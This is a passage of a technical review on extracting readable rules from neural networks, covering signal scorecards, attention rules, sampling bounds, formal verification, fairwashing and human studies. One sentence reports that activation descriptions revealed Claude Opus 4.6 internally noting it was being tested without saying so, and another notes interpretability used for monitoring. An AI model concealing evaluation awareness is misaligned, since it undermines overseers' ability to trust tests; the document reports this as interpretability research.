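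The template with eight occupations allows only 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 sentences. The samples contained between 124 and 546, counting repeats, so in six of the 16 settings the sample was larger than the number of possible sentences. Labelling a sample took less than nine minutes, so Ozaki and colleagues could have run each model on all 360 sentences and measured a tree's fidelity exactly. The Horn algorithm was even less efficient, taking 12 to 16 hours per run with 200 equivalence queries. These methods would be more useful for a template with ten blanks and ten options per blank, which allows ten billion sentences.

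An extracted rule may also hold only for its template. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the tense of a template changed the apparent links between gender and occupation. The rules also leave out how much more probable one pronoun is than the other. For one sentence about a nurse, a model gave "She" a probability of 79% and "He" 7%, but probabilities of 51% and 49% would have produced the same rule. A model that had learned the true share of women among nurses and always chose the likelier pronoun would also have produced it, so the rule doesn't show whether the model exaggerates the real imbalance.

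### Finding named signals inside the model

A spam filter has to handle messages that fit no template. Gao and colleagues' method, J-Miner, therefore takes its rule conditions from the classifier's internal activations, which makes it decompositional.

A language model represents each token of the text as a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest scores normally indicate which tokens are likely to come next. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer to see which words it is closest to. J-Miner uses a version of this technique called the Jacobian lens, which calculates

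scores = *U* × Norm(*J* × *h*)

Here *h* is the vector from the middle layer. The matrix *J* estimates how a small change in that vector would affect the vectors in the last layer, averaged over many ordinary texts. Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and *U* is its output matrix.

Gao and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, for each task. They then extracted rules from each copy in four steps.

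1. They applied the lens to every token of a text in the later layers (14 to 23) and kept the three highest-scoring words each time.
2. They combined these words into one list per text. Each word then became a yes/no variable, or signal, which is active if the word is on the list. They removed words that name the task or its classes, such as "toxic", because those could give away the answer.
3. They dropped signals that were active in fewer than 3% of texts and ranked the rest by how well they separated the classifier's own predictions.
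4. They took the top 16 signals and fitted a scorecard to the classifier's predictions. They also searched for a logical rule with at most five conditions, joined by "and" and "or".

The ranking in the third step uses the gap

Δ = |P(active if the model predicts class 1) − P(active if it predicts class 0)|

Suppose the signal "cash" is active in 70% of the messages that the model classifies as spam and in 10% of the others, a gap (Δ) of 0.6. The rule "spam if 'cash' is active" agrees with the model on 70% of the messages it classifies as spam and 90% of the others. If both classes count equally, the rule's fidelity is 80%, or 1/2 + Δ/2. Gao and colleagues prove that no other rule using only this signal can do better, so ranking signals by Δ puts the best single signals first.

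The ranking doesn't account for whether a signal adds anything to those above it. With two signals, this made little difference to average fidelity, which was 81.1% for the top two and 82.1% for the pairs chosen by exhaustive search. Finding the smallest set of signals that reaches a given fidelity is NP-hard in general.

One of the texts was "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The lens showed "amazing" at the word "soooo", and "bad" and "worse" were active too. In the scorecard, "amazing" counts towards a positive review, but the other two signals outweigh it. The logical rule classifies a text as positive only if "bad" and "worse" are both inactive. Both methods therefore classify this text as negative, as the model does.

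### How well the signals reproduce the predictions

The table shows fidelity on texts that Gao and colleagues had not used to choose signals or fit rules.

| Task | One signal | 16 signals | Logical rule | 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% |
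| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Toxic comments | 77.8% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 71.7% |

On average, a single signal did better than 16 words. The researchers repeated the comparison on four of the tasks with six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. The signals beat the words in all 24 cases, by 11.5 to 35.5 percentage points. The advantage nearly disappeared on a hate-speech dataset with more than two classes, where the scorecard's fidelity was 66.0% with signals and 65.3% with words.

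The signals do more than detect words in the text. When a signal was active, its own word appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time on average. When the researchers ignored the cases where the word appeared and refitted the scorecards, average fidelity hardly changed (88.6%).

This also makes the rules harder to check. A doctor can see whether a patient's cholesterol is above 200, but nobody can tell whether "amazing" is active without running the model. The scorecard shows how 16 signals combine into a prediction, but not how the model gets those signals from the text, which may be most of what the model does. If a rule classifies a comment as toxic when "hate" is active, an auditor can't tell from the rule which comments activate "hate".

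At layer 14, the signals contain information that the model has not yet turned into an answer. Gao and colleagues tested signals from this layer alone on sentiment, film reviews and toxic comments, and fidelity was between 83% and 89%. At the same layer, the answer read directly from the end of the prompt, where the model eventually gives its prediction, matched the final one only 55–60% of the time. However, signals for words like "bad" and "hate" are already close to an answer.

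The names of the signals may also be misleading. A scorecard could have high fidelity even if some of its signals had the wrong names, because fidelity depends only on when the signals are active. In a comparison on four tasks, a simpler lens without the matrix *J* gave slightly higher fidelity than the Jacobian lens (90.8% against 89.9%), but only 24 of its 64 signals had complete English words as names, compared with 63 for the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the text positions used to calculate *J* are very noisy and distort the average. They describe an improved lens that mostly discards these positions and more reliably identifies the intermediate concepts a model uses. Gao and colleagues used the original version.

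### Deleting the words behind a signal

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the words behind a signal influence the classifier. For each text, they took the active signal with the largest effect on the scorecard and deleted the words where the lens had read it. They checked whether the classifier's preference between the two classes moved in the direction the scorecard predicted. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words from the same text.

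In one toxic comment, the lens returned "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the margin from +7.00 to −6.13, so the classifier no longer labeled the comment toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead did not change the prediction.

Across the six tasks, the classifier's margin moved in the predicted direction for 61% of texts on average after a targeted deletion and 48% after a random one. The difference ranged from 6.7 percentage points on sarcasm to 21.5 on toxic comments and was statistically significant on every task. The signals therefore help locate words that matter to the classifier, but for nearly four in ten texts the margin moved the wrong way or not at all after a targeted deletion. The test excluded 37% of the texts, including those with no active signal and those where the deletion would have removed half the words or more.

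Deleting a word can affect several signals at once. In the toxic comment, three others switched off along with "hate". Gao and colleagues therefore don't present the test as evidence that any single signal causes the prediction. Altering one signal inside the model while leaving the text unchanged would test that more directly.

### The 281 mistakes

The six classifiers were wrong on 281 of the 3,300 test texts. These cases matter most to an auditor, and they help show whether a scorecard describes the model or just the task. Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of scorecard on these 281 texts. One used the same 16 signals as before, but with weights refitted to the true labels instead of the model's predictions.

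| Scorecard | Average fidelity on all texts | Mistakes repeated, out of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 signals, fitted to the model's predictions | 88.8% | 186 (66.2%) |
| 16 signals, refitted to the true labels | 88.7% | 179 (63.7%) |
| 16 words, fitted to the model's predictions | 71.7% | 143 (50.9%) |

Given these figures and the fidelity on each task, the original scorecards matched about 90% of the model's correct predictions but only 66% of its mistakes, so an auditor who relied on them would miss about a third of the mistakes.

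Refitting the scorecards to the true labels made almost no difference. The original and refitted sets differed by seven repeated mistakes out of 281, and on sarcasm the refitted scorecard repeated one more mistake than the original. Gao and colleagues report a significance test for the difference between signals and words, but not for the difference made by refitting. Because weights fitted without the model's predictions do practically as well, a fidelity of 88.8% is little evidence that the original weights describe how this model combines its signals.

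The choice of texts may explain part of this. Three-quarters of the texts used to fit the scorecards had also been used to train the classifier. It probably classified most of them correctly, so its predictions would have nearly matched the true labels. Texts that were new to the classifier would include more of its mistakes, and the scorecards could be fitted to those.

The refitted scorecards still repeated 36 more mistakes than the word scorecards did, even though their weights were fitted to the true labels. The most likely reason is that the signals contain the model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat comments about a certain religion as hostile, so that these comments activate "hate". Any sensible scorecard that uses this signal will classify them as toxic, whichever labels determined its weights. An auditor who reads "hate: add 2 points" will see nothing wrong, and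 would have to look at the comments that activate the signal to find the mistake.

Alternatively, some of the 281 texts might mislead almost any classifier or be labeled incorrectly. The word scorecards repeated half of the mistakes without using any internal signals. Even the refitted scorecards aren't fully independent of the model, because Gao and colleagues had used its predictions to choose the 16 signals. A stricter comparison would build scorecards from a different classifier's signals. If those scorecards repeated nearly as many of the same mistakes, the cause would be the texts or their labels, not something peculiar to this model.

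A scorecard can match the classifier's predictions even when some of the signals it receives are wrong. Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller language model to predict the 16 signals from the text and passed its predictions to the original scorecard. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though the small model got an average of 3.7 signals wrong. When they also trained it to imitate the classifier's final answers, fidelity rose to 93.3% and the average number of wrong signals rose to 4.2. The wrong signals tended to push the score towards the classifier's answer. The small model and scorecard are useful as a substitute that takes less compute than the classifier, but someone using them to check the classifier would be reading signals that were not active inside it.

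### Rules for attention

J-Miner treats the signals as given. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain how some internal signals arise in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied its attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another. For each token, a head gives that token and every earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up their weighted contributions.

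Single numbers in the head's output rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from thousands. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues looked for combinations of input features that switch it on or off. They describe three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** depend on an earlier token and the current one. One feature becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier.
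- **Absence rules** describe tokens that prevent a feature from becoming active. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. The activation of one feature tends to be higher when "games" appears several times.

Absence rules work because each token's attention weight is its share of the total attention strength, so adding a strong token lowers the weight of the others. Suppose "://" has a strength of 8 and the other tokens have a combined strength of 2. Then "://" gets 80% of the weight. If "twitter" appears with a strength of 30, the total rises to 40 and the share of "://" drops to 20%. The feature is then only a quarter as strong, even if "twitter" contributes nothing to it.

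Each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of input features. The researchers used the model's weights to narrow these down to 10,000, then a small set of texts to find the most important ones. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the descriptions were less accurate in later layers.

Absence rules are common, though Friedman and colleagues are inconsistent about how common. In different places, they report that over a quarter, over a third, and a majority of features have one. To confirm the effect, they inserted the interfering word into texts that matched a skip-gram rule. This weakened the feature's activation, and more copies weakened it further. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this effect, because the interfering word keeps texts out of that set.

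The researchers' main test has a similar weakness. They tested the rules on the texts that activated each feature most strongly and on random texts that didn't activate it. Suppose a feature activates on web addresses but not on Twitter addresses. A rule that fires for every web address would be wrong, but few random texts contain a Twitter address, so the rule would still score well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are hard to detect with this kind of test.

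The number of rules is another obstacle. The rule "2 of 3" could replace a single unit, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers used 2,048 features for each head. At 100 rules per feature, the attention heads would need about 29 million rules. That count excludes the model's other layers, and current language models are far larger.

### Explaining mechanisms or translating activations

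Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. The team has found a complete account of the mechanisms difficult to achieve and has made more progress translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these translations in monitoring its models, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

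In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He thinks earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable problems in their design and in the tools for studying them. If he is right, extracted rules could use neurons as conditions, without sparse autoencoders, but they would still have to describe how very large numbers of neurons work together.

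*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation vector, and another copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. This training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so they checked the results with other methods. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned it.

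Each description covers one activation in one text, so it doesn't tell an auditor how the model would respond to a different text. J-Miner's scorecard applies to every text, but only because the classifier chooses from a fixed set of answers. A chatbot that writes whole paragraphs has no such set, so an auditor would first have to pick a yes/no question about its behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request, and then extract rules for that question.

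## How far agreement between rules and model can be trusted

Most of the fidelity figures in the earlier examples come from samples of a few hundred or a few thousand cases. A sample can show that the rules and the model usually agree, but it can't exclude disagreement on rare inputs. A proof can exclude it but is hard to obtain. Even rules that match the model on every case can mislead readers about which features the model uses.

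### What a sample can establish

Suppose an auditor runs the rules and the network on 1,000 new patients and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.3%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3%. Among 100,000 patients, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 300 disagreements.

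Such a test can miss rare behaviour completely. If one patient in 10,000 triggers a fault, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 1,000 patients will trigger it. The auditor would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The calculation assumes that somebody fixed the rules before choosing the test cases. A tree program considers many trees and keeps one that fits its sample, so the fit may be partly luck. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory from the 1980s, allows for this. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network on more than a share *ε* of all cases. The chance that it nevertheless matches the network on *m* random cases is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−*εm*</sup>. If the program can choose among |*H*| trees, the chance that any such bad tree passes is at most |*H*| times as large. Keeping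 that chance below *δ* requires

*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × ln(|*H*|/*δ*)

A tree with three questions, each chosen from 22 yes/no conditions, can have 5 shapes. There are 22<sup>3</sup> ways to choose the questions and 2<sup>4</sup> ways to label the leaves, which gives 851,840 possible trees. To guarantee 95% fidelity with 95% confidence, the program needs about 333 cases with no mismatch between the tree and the model. For trees with 18 questions, it needs about 1,800. If a single tree were fixed in advance, about 60 would be enough.

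Extracted trees rarely match every case in the sample. For their gender-bias trees, Ozaki and colleagues therefore derived a version that allows up to *k* mismatches:

*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × [ln(|*H*|(*k* + 1)*ε*<sup>1−*k*</sup>/*δ*) + *k*] + *k*

They used it to guarantee 80% fidelity with 90% confidence, but the formula gives too small a sample size. With two candidate trees, no mismatches, *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 10%, the logarithm is negative, so the formula would guarantee 99% fidelity with no examples. One step of the proof treats *ε*<sup>0</sup>, which is 1, as no larger than *ε*. Another replaces *m* with a smaller number in a term that grows with *m*. An auditor can avoid the problem by testing the finished tree on fresh cases, because the simpler calculation for fixed rules then applies.

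Like any fidelity figure, these guarantees hold only for cases from the same distribution as the sample. A tree that disagrees with the network on every pregnant patient and no one else could have 99% fidelity in a general hospital and almost none in a maternity clinic.

### Fidelity leaf by leaf

A single fidelity figure also hides differences between parts of the tree. An ordinary tree does estimate fidelity for each leaf, as the share of the leaf's training cases that the network puts in the majority class. These estimates tend to be too high because the program chose its questions to make the leaves look uniform. For example, if a leaf has five training cases and the network classifies them all as "ill", the estimate is 100%.

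Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, corrected the estimates with cases that the tree had not seen. They trained a network on two-thirds of the training data, extracted a tree from its predictions on the same cases, and kept the remaining third for calibration. They then applied Venn-Abers prediction, which adds a new case to the calibration set twice, once with each possible answer from the network, and calculates a probability each time. The two probabilities are the ends of an interval.

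In the simplest situation, the interval depends only on the calibration cases in the same leaf. Suppose there are 20 and the network classifies 19 as "ill". The interval then runs from 19/21, or 90.5%, if the new case is counted as "healthy", to 20/21, or 95.2%, if it is counted as "ill". With 200 calibration cases and 190 classified as "ill", it would run only from 94.5% to 95.0%. A wide interval therefore indicates that the estimate rests on few cases. The full method also merges leaves where necessary, so that the corrected probability never falls as the tree's original estimate rises.

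Johansson and colleagues demonstrated the method by predicting whether each of 12,665 molecules inhibits CYP2C19, an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. A drug that inhibits it can cause other drugs to build up to harmful levels. Their network had five hidden layers and 91,456 parameters, and was 76.4% accurate. The extracted tree was 71.8% accurate, so the two must have disagreed on at least 4.6% of the molecules. Three of the tree's leaves are below. LogP measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and the carbon fraction is the share of carbon atoms with only single bonds.

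| Conditions | Network's prediction | Fidelity interval |
|---|---|---|
| LogP at most 1.2 | No inhibition | 96.1–100% |
| LogP above 4.1, carbon fraction at most 0.34, at most 6 aromatic rings, at most 3 rings, at least 5 rotatable bonds | Inhibition | 92.9–99.5% |
| LogP above 2.5, carbon fraction between 0.47 and 0.56 | No clear pattern | 45.1–65.6% |

A chemist can compare the first two rules with what is known about the enzyme. (The condition about aromatic rings in the second rule has no effect, since a molecule with at most three rings can't have more than six aromatic ones.) The third leaf gives the chemist nothing to check. The network may be right about those molecules, but this tree doesn't describe how it classifies them.

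On 25 benchmark datasets, fidelity estimates for the uncalibrated trees were six percentage points too high on average, and 19 points too high on a set of sonar readings. Calibration removed nearly all of this bias, but the trees' actual fidelity to the networks averaged about 88% with or without it.

An interval describes an average over similar cases, so Johansson and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a user would "always know exactly" how well the tree approximates the model for every case. A leaf with 97% fidelity could disagree with the network about the same small group of patients every time. Their calibrated trees also describe networks trained on two-thirds of the data, but an auditor wants to know about the network in use. Calibrating fidelity requires only the network's predictions, not the true answers, so a hospital could keep its network as it is and calibrate the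 tree on new patients who have no diagnosis yet.

### Proving that a rule holds

A proof covers every input that meets a rule's conditions, however rare. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard three questions are to answer:

- Does the network obey the rules on every input?
- Are the rules consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them at once?
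- Are they exhaustive, meaning that they leave at most one possible output for every input?

In a tree that predicts classes, every case reaches exactly one leaf, so the rules can neither contradict each other nor leave a gap. Unordered rules can do both. For example, the rules "if over 60, then high risk" and "if blood pressure is normal, then low risk" conflict for a 70-year-old with normal blood pressure, and neither applies to a 40-year-old with high blood pressure.

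The question about the network is harder. A single input that breaks a rule disproves it, and anyone can check that input by running the network, but proving the rule means excluding every such input. Problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked justifications like this form the class co-NP, and the hardest of them are called co-NP-complete. Wurm proved that checking ordinary if-then rules, M-of-N rules and monotonicity rules is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, the common type that outputs zero up to a threshold and then grows with its input.

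Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output can reach 1 exactly when some combination of true and false values makes the formula true. The rule "the output always stays below 1" then holds exactly when no combination does. A program that could quickly check rules for every network could therefore quickly decide whether any given formula can be true. That would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

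The difficulty comes from the on/off states of the units. Once these states are fixed, the network is a linear formula, and finding an input that breaks the rule is easy. But 100 hidden units have up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Solvers can exclude many combinations at once, so they often succeed on small networks. Wurm's result rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless P = NP.

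Deciding whether ordinary rules are consistent or exhaustive is also at least this hard in general. It is trivial for monotonicity rules, which are always consistent and never exhaustive, because a network that gives every input the same output obeys all of them.

Wurm also proved that a finite set of if-then or M-of-N rules can determine a ReLU network's numerical output exactly only if that output is the same for every input. Each rule can restrict the output only to a fixed range or set of values, but the output of any non-constant ReLU network slopes somewhere. Within a small enough region of that slope, one can shift the outputs without breaking any rule. The theorem applies to numerical scores, so a finite set of rules can still reproduce every *class* that a network predicts.

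### Rules with a verifier attached

Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but a tool called Prophecy had been extracting and verifying them since 2019. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe the current version in *Prophecy*. The tool runs a network on many inputs, records the activations in one layer and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from them. Each path to a leaf with only one label becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off, the output is class 1". Prophecy then passes the rule that covers the most training examples to Marabou, a program that looks for inputs on which the rule fails.

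Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, it ran for 20 minutes and showed that no input in the region would be classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

The successful proof shows little about how the network recognises digits. Its rule uses a layer with ten neurons, which appears to hold the network's scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other nine scores. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so only the score for 9 could exceed the score for 5, and Marabou had little left to prove. A proof of the rule for 2, which uses an earlier layer with 32 neurons, would have shown more.

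These proofs also cover only part of the possible inputs. Prophecy restricts the pixels and neurons to the ranges that occur in the training images covered by the rule. If the proof fails, it tries smaller regions, down to a single training image if necessary, for which the proof is certain to succeed. Readers therefore need to know how large the region was when Prophecy is said to have proved a rule.

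Gopinath and colleagues also used Prophecy, without attempting a proof, on CLIP, a larger model that matches images with captions. They looked for activations that indicate when CLIP will confuse cars with trucks. There were 263,168 activations per image and only 97 misclassified images. One rule for detecting errors was right on all the training images it covered but on only 36% of the test images. With so many activations to choose from, a program that builds decision trees can easily find some that separate a few dozen images by chance.

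### Proving something about the tree instead

Another approach is to extract a tree, prove that the tree is safe and use it in place of the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for networks that control something, such as the paddle in a video game. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action it takes.
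2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records, train another tree and repeat.

The third step matters because a tree's small errors can lead it into situations that the network never reaches. VIPER also gives the most weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm, and little to those where either action is acceptable, as in Craven's elevator example. On the Atari game Pong, this weighting reduced the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769.

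Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong, in which the paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Both the network and the tree lasted the full 250 steps in all 50 test games. But a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Adding one question to the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that each repaired version never loses.

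The network didn't make that mistake. An extracted tree and its network may therefore each have faults that the other lacks. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they had "no way of knowing" whether the network could lose from some other position. The proof is valuable only if the tree controls the paddle, because it doesn't cover how the network plays.

Even for the tree, the proof depends on a model of the game with no friction and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. In another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

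Decision trees are far easier to verify than neural networks. Researchers measured how far the inputs in Atari Pong could change before the chosen action did. This took under three seconds per situation for the tree. A verifier for a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

Replacing the network with a tree works only if the tree can do the network's job. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the network well. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to get within about 4% of the network's score on a simulated running robot. A tree that size is too large for a person to read, though a computer may be able to verify it.

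### Whether an imperfect copy is worth reading

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that separate explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". If the explanations matched the model perfectly, people could use them and discard the model. If they match it 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and users who can't tell which explanations are wrong have no reason to trust the rules or the model.

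This is a strong argument against approving a model because its extracted rules look reasonable, but a weaker one against using rules to find faults. If a rule suggests that a network treats asthma as protective, researchers can test this by querying the network directly, and then the rule's accuracy no longer matters. Someone who finds nothing suspicious in the rules has no such test to run. Calibrated leaves also address part of the objection, because users can see from them which rules to doubt. And a tree that matches a network perfectly may still be worth extracting, because researchers might not have found it without training the network first.

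Rudin also objects that rules can match a model's predictions while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, the commercial score for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS appears to use them in a way that a linear model can't represent. The linear model could therefore have given race a weight even if COMPAS didn't use race. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

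Extracted rules can also leave out a feature that the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that this can happen even at 100% fidelity. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone from one ethnic group and accepts everyone else, and in the bank's records three postcodes contain all of that group and nobody else. The rule "reject applicants from these postcodes" then matches the model on every record without mentioning ethnicity, and no fidelity test on similar records could reveal the difference.

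To show that this could happen in practice, Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a bail classifier that explicitly uses race and gender. They then changed a rule-extraction program to exclude both features and favour ones that experts expect, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The resulting rules looked reasonable. An auditor who could query the classifier would discover the problem by changing only the race in each record. That test would miss a model that uses postcode as a substitute for race, because its predictions would stay the same.

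### Rules chosen to look fair

A company could exploit this freedom deliberately. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that fears an audit and searches for rules that make its model look fairer than it is. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

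(1 − *β*) × disagreement + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × number of rules

where *β* sets how much fairness counts and *λ* how much brevity counts. They tried 12 settings on each dataset and generated 50 rule lists with each. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they picked the one with the highest fidelity.

| Data | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
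| Income above $50,000 (men and women) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (white and Black defendants) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

On the income data, an auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the model but the least important in the rule list.

Fidelity does limit this kind of deception if the auditor measures it separately for each group. If the rules and the model disagree on at most 1% of men and 1% of women, each group's rate can differ by at most one percentage point, so the gap between the groups under the rules can differ from the gap under the model by at most two. An overall fidelity of 90.8% allows a much larger difference. The deception works on auditors who see only what the company chooses to show them. An auditor who has the model's own decisions can calculate the gap directly and doesn't need the rules for this purpose.

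In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading rules also worked for people whose cases were not used to build them, and that the rules could transfer from one opaque model to another. Detecting such rules in practice will therefore be difficult. The researchers propose calculating the range of unfairness among all rule sets with high fidelity. If that range runs from 2 to 15 points, a company that presents a rule set with 2 points has given very little evidence that its model is fair.

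### Different trees from the same model

Extracted rules can mislead an auditor even when the company is honest. If many trees match a model about equally well, which one the auditor sees depends on chance. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, tried to remove this randomness by generating enough synthetic examples at each node. Their program compares the best split with each alternative and estimates how likely the alternative is to do better on a new sample. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit, the program generates more examples.

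The number needed follows from the normal distribution. Suppose that after 1,000 examples there is a 20% chance that a new sample would favour the runner-up, and the limit is 5%. These probabilities correspond to 0.84 and 1.645 standard deviations. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the program needs about

1,000 × (1.645/0.84)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 3,800

examples. If two questions are almost equally good, the number can become enormous, and if they are exactly tied, no number is enough. The program therefore stops at a maximum and takes whichever question is ahead.

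Zhou and colleagues argue that an unstable tree is acceptable as a replacement for the model. The tree then makes the decisions, so it is a correct explanation of them even if chance partly determined its structure. But someone who wants to learn about the original model needs a tree that would come out the same if the extraction were repeated.

Their method doesn't always achieve this. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) reports that it failed to produce a stable structure in 100 repetitions on breast-cancer data. The paper suggests that this happens because each question in a growing tree depends on the earlier ones. It proposes a more general procedure that also works for other kinds of readable model.

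Comparing trees by eye can exaggerate their differences. One tree may split patients by age and then blood pressure, and another by blood pressure and then age, yet both may produce the same four groups. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) therefore runs the same cases through both trees and measures how similar the resulting groups are.

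A stable tree can still be misleading if the synthetic patients are unrealistic. An auditor could learn more by extracting several trees with similar fidelity and looking for patterns they share. If asthma lowers the predicted risk in all of them, that pattern is a good candidate for a direct test on the network. A pattern that appears in only one tree may be an artifact of that tree.

### Networks that convert exactly into formulas

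Some researchers avoid the approximation by designing networks that people can translate into logic without loss. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. In this logic, "*x* and *y*" has the value

max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

A unit that adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and keeps the result between 0 and 1 calculates "and". Without the subtraction, it calculates "or". If every weight in a network is −1, 0 or 1 and every unit has a suitable constant, the whole network computes a logical formula, and extracting that formula gives 100% fidelity on every input.

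Such a network is hard to train because ordinary training produces weights like 0.37, and forcing them to whole numbers can ruin the predictions. Leandro compared three ways of doing this on six small datasets. Only one formula in all the experiments could be read off without approximation. It classifies robots in MONK-3, an artificial problem, by body shape and jacket colour with 97.2% accuracy. The method that found it averaged 71.4% over ten runs on the same problem.

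On heart disease, the three methods averaged between 57% and 61%, little better than always giving the more common answer. Leandro presents a heart-disease formula with 85% accuracy, but this is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which all ten runs of the same method scored exactly 60%.

Rudin's objection doesn't apply to these networks, because the formula is the model. They are transparent models trained like networks, and so far they lose much of the accuracy that makes opaque models attractive. A hospital also can't use them to check an ordinary network it already uses.

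### Whether people can use the rules

Even a perfectly faithful set of rules is useful only if its readers understand it. In an experiment published in 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and if-then rules. People answered questions about a model faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables, which they also found easiest to use. Converting rules into a table changes no predictions, so fidelity stays the same.

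Lakkaraju and Bastani cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people found it harder to work out a model's predictions from longer explanations. They also cite 2019 work by Lage and colleagues, who tested how well people could predict a system's output, check whether an output fits the explanation, and judge how the output would change with a different input.

A person can do well on all three tasks without noticing that a model has learned something dangerous. A doctor could correctly apply the rule that asthma means lower risk to every patient without ever questioning it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded the people who saw it.

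Lakkaraju and Bastani tested their misleading bail rules on experts in law and criminal justice. The experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules as when they saw the classifier itself. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared, and they could not have learned from the rules that the classifier used both.
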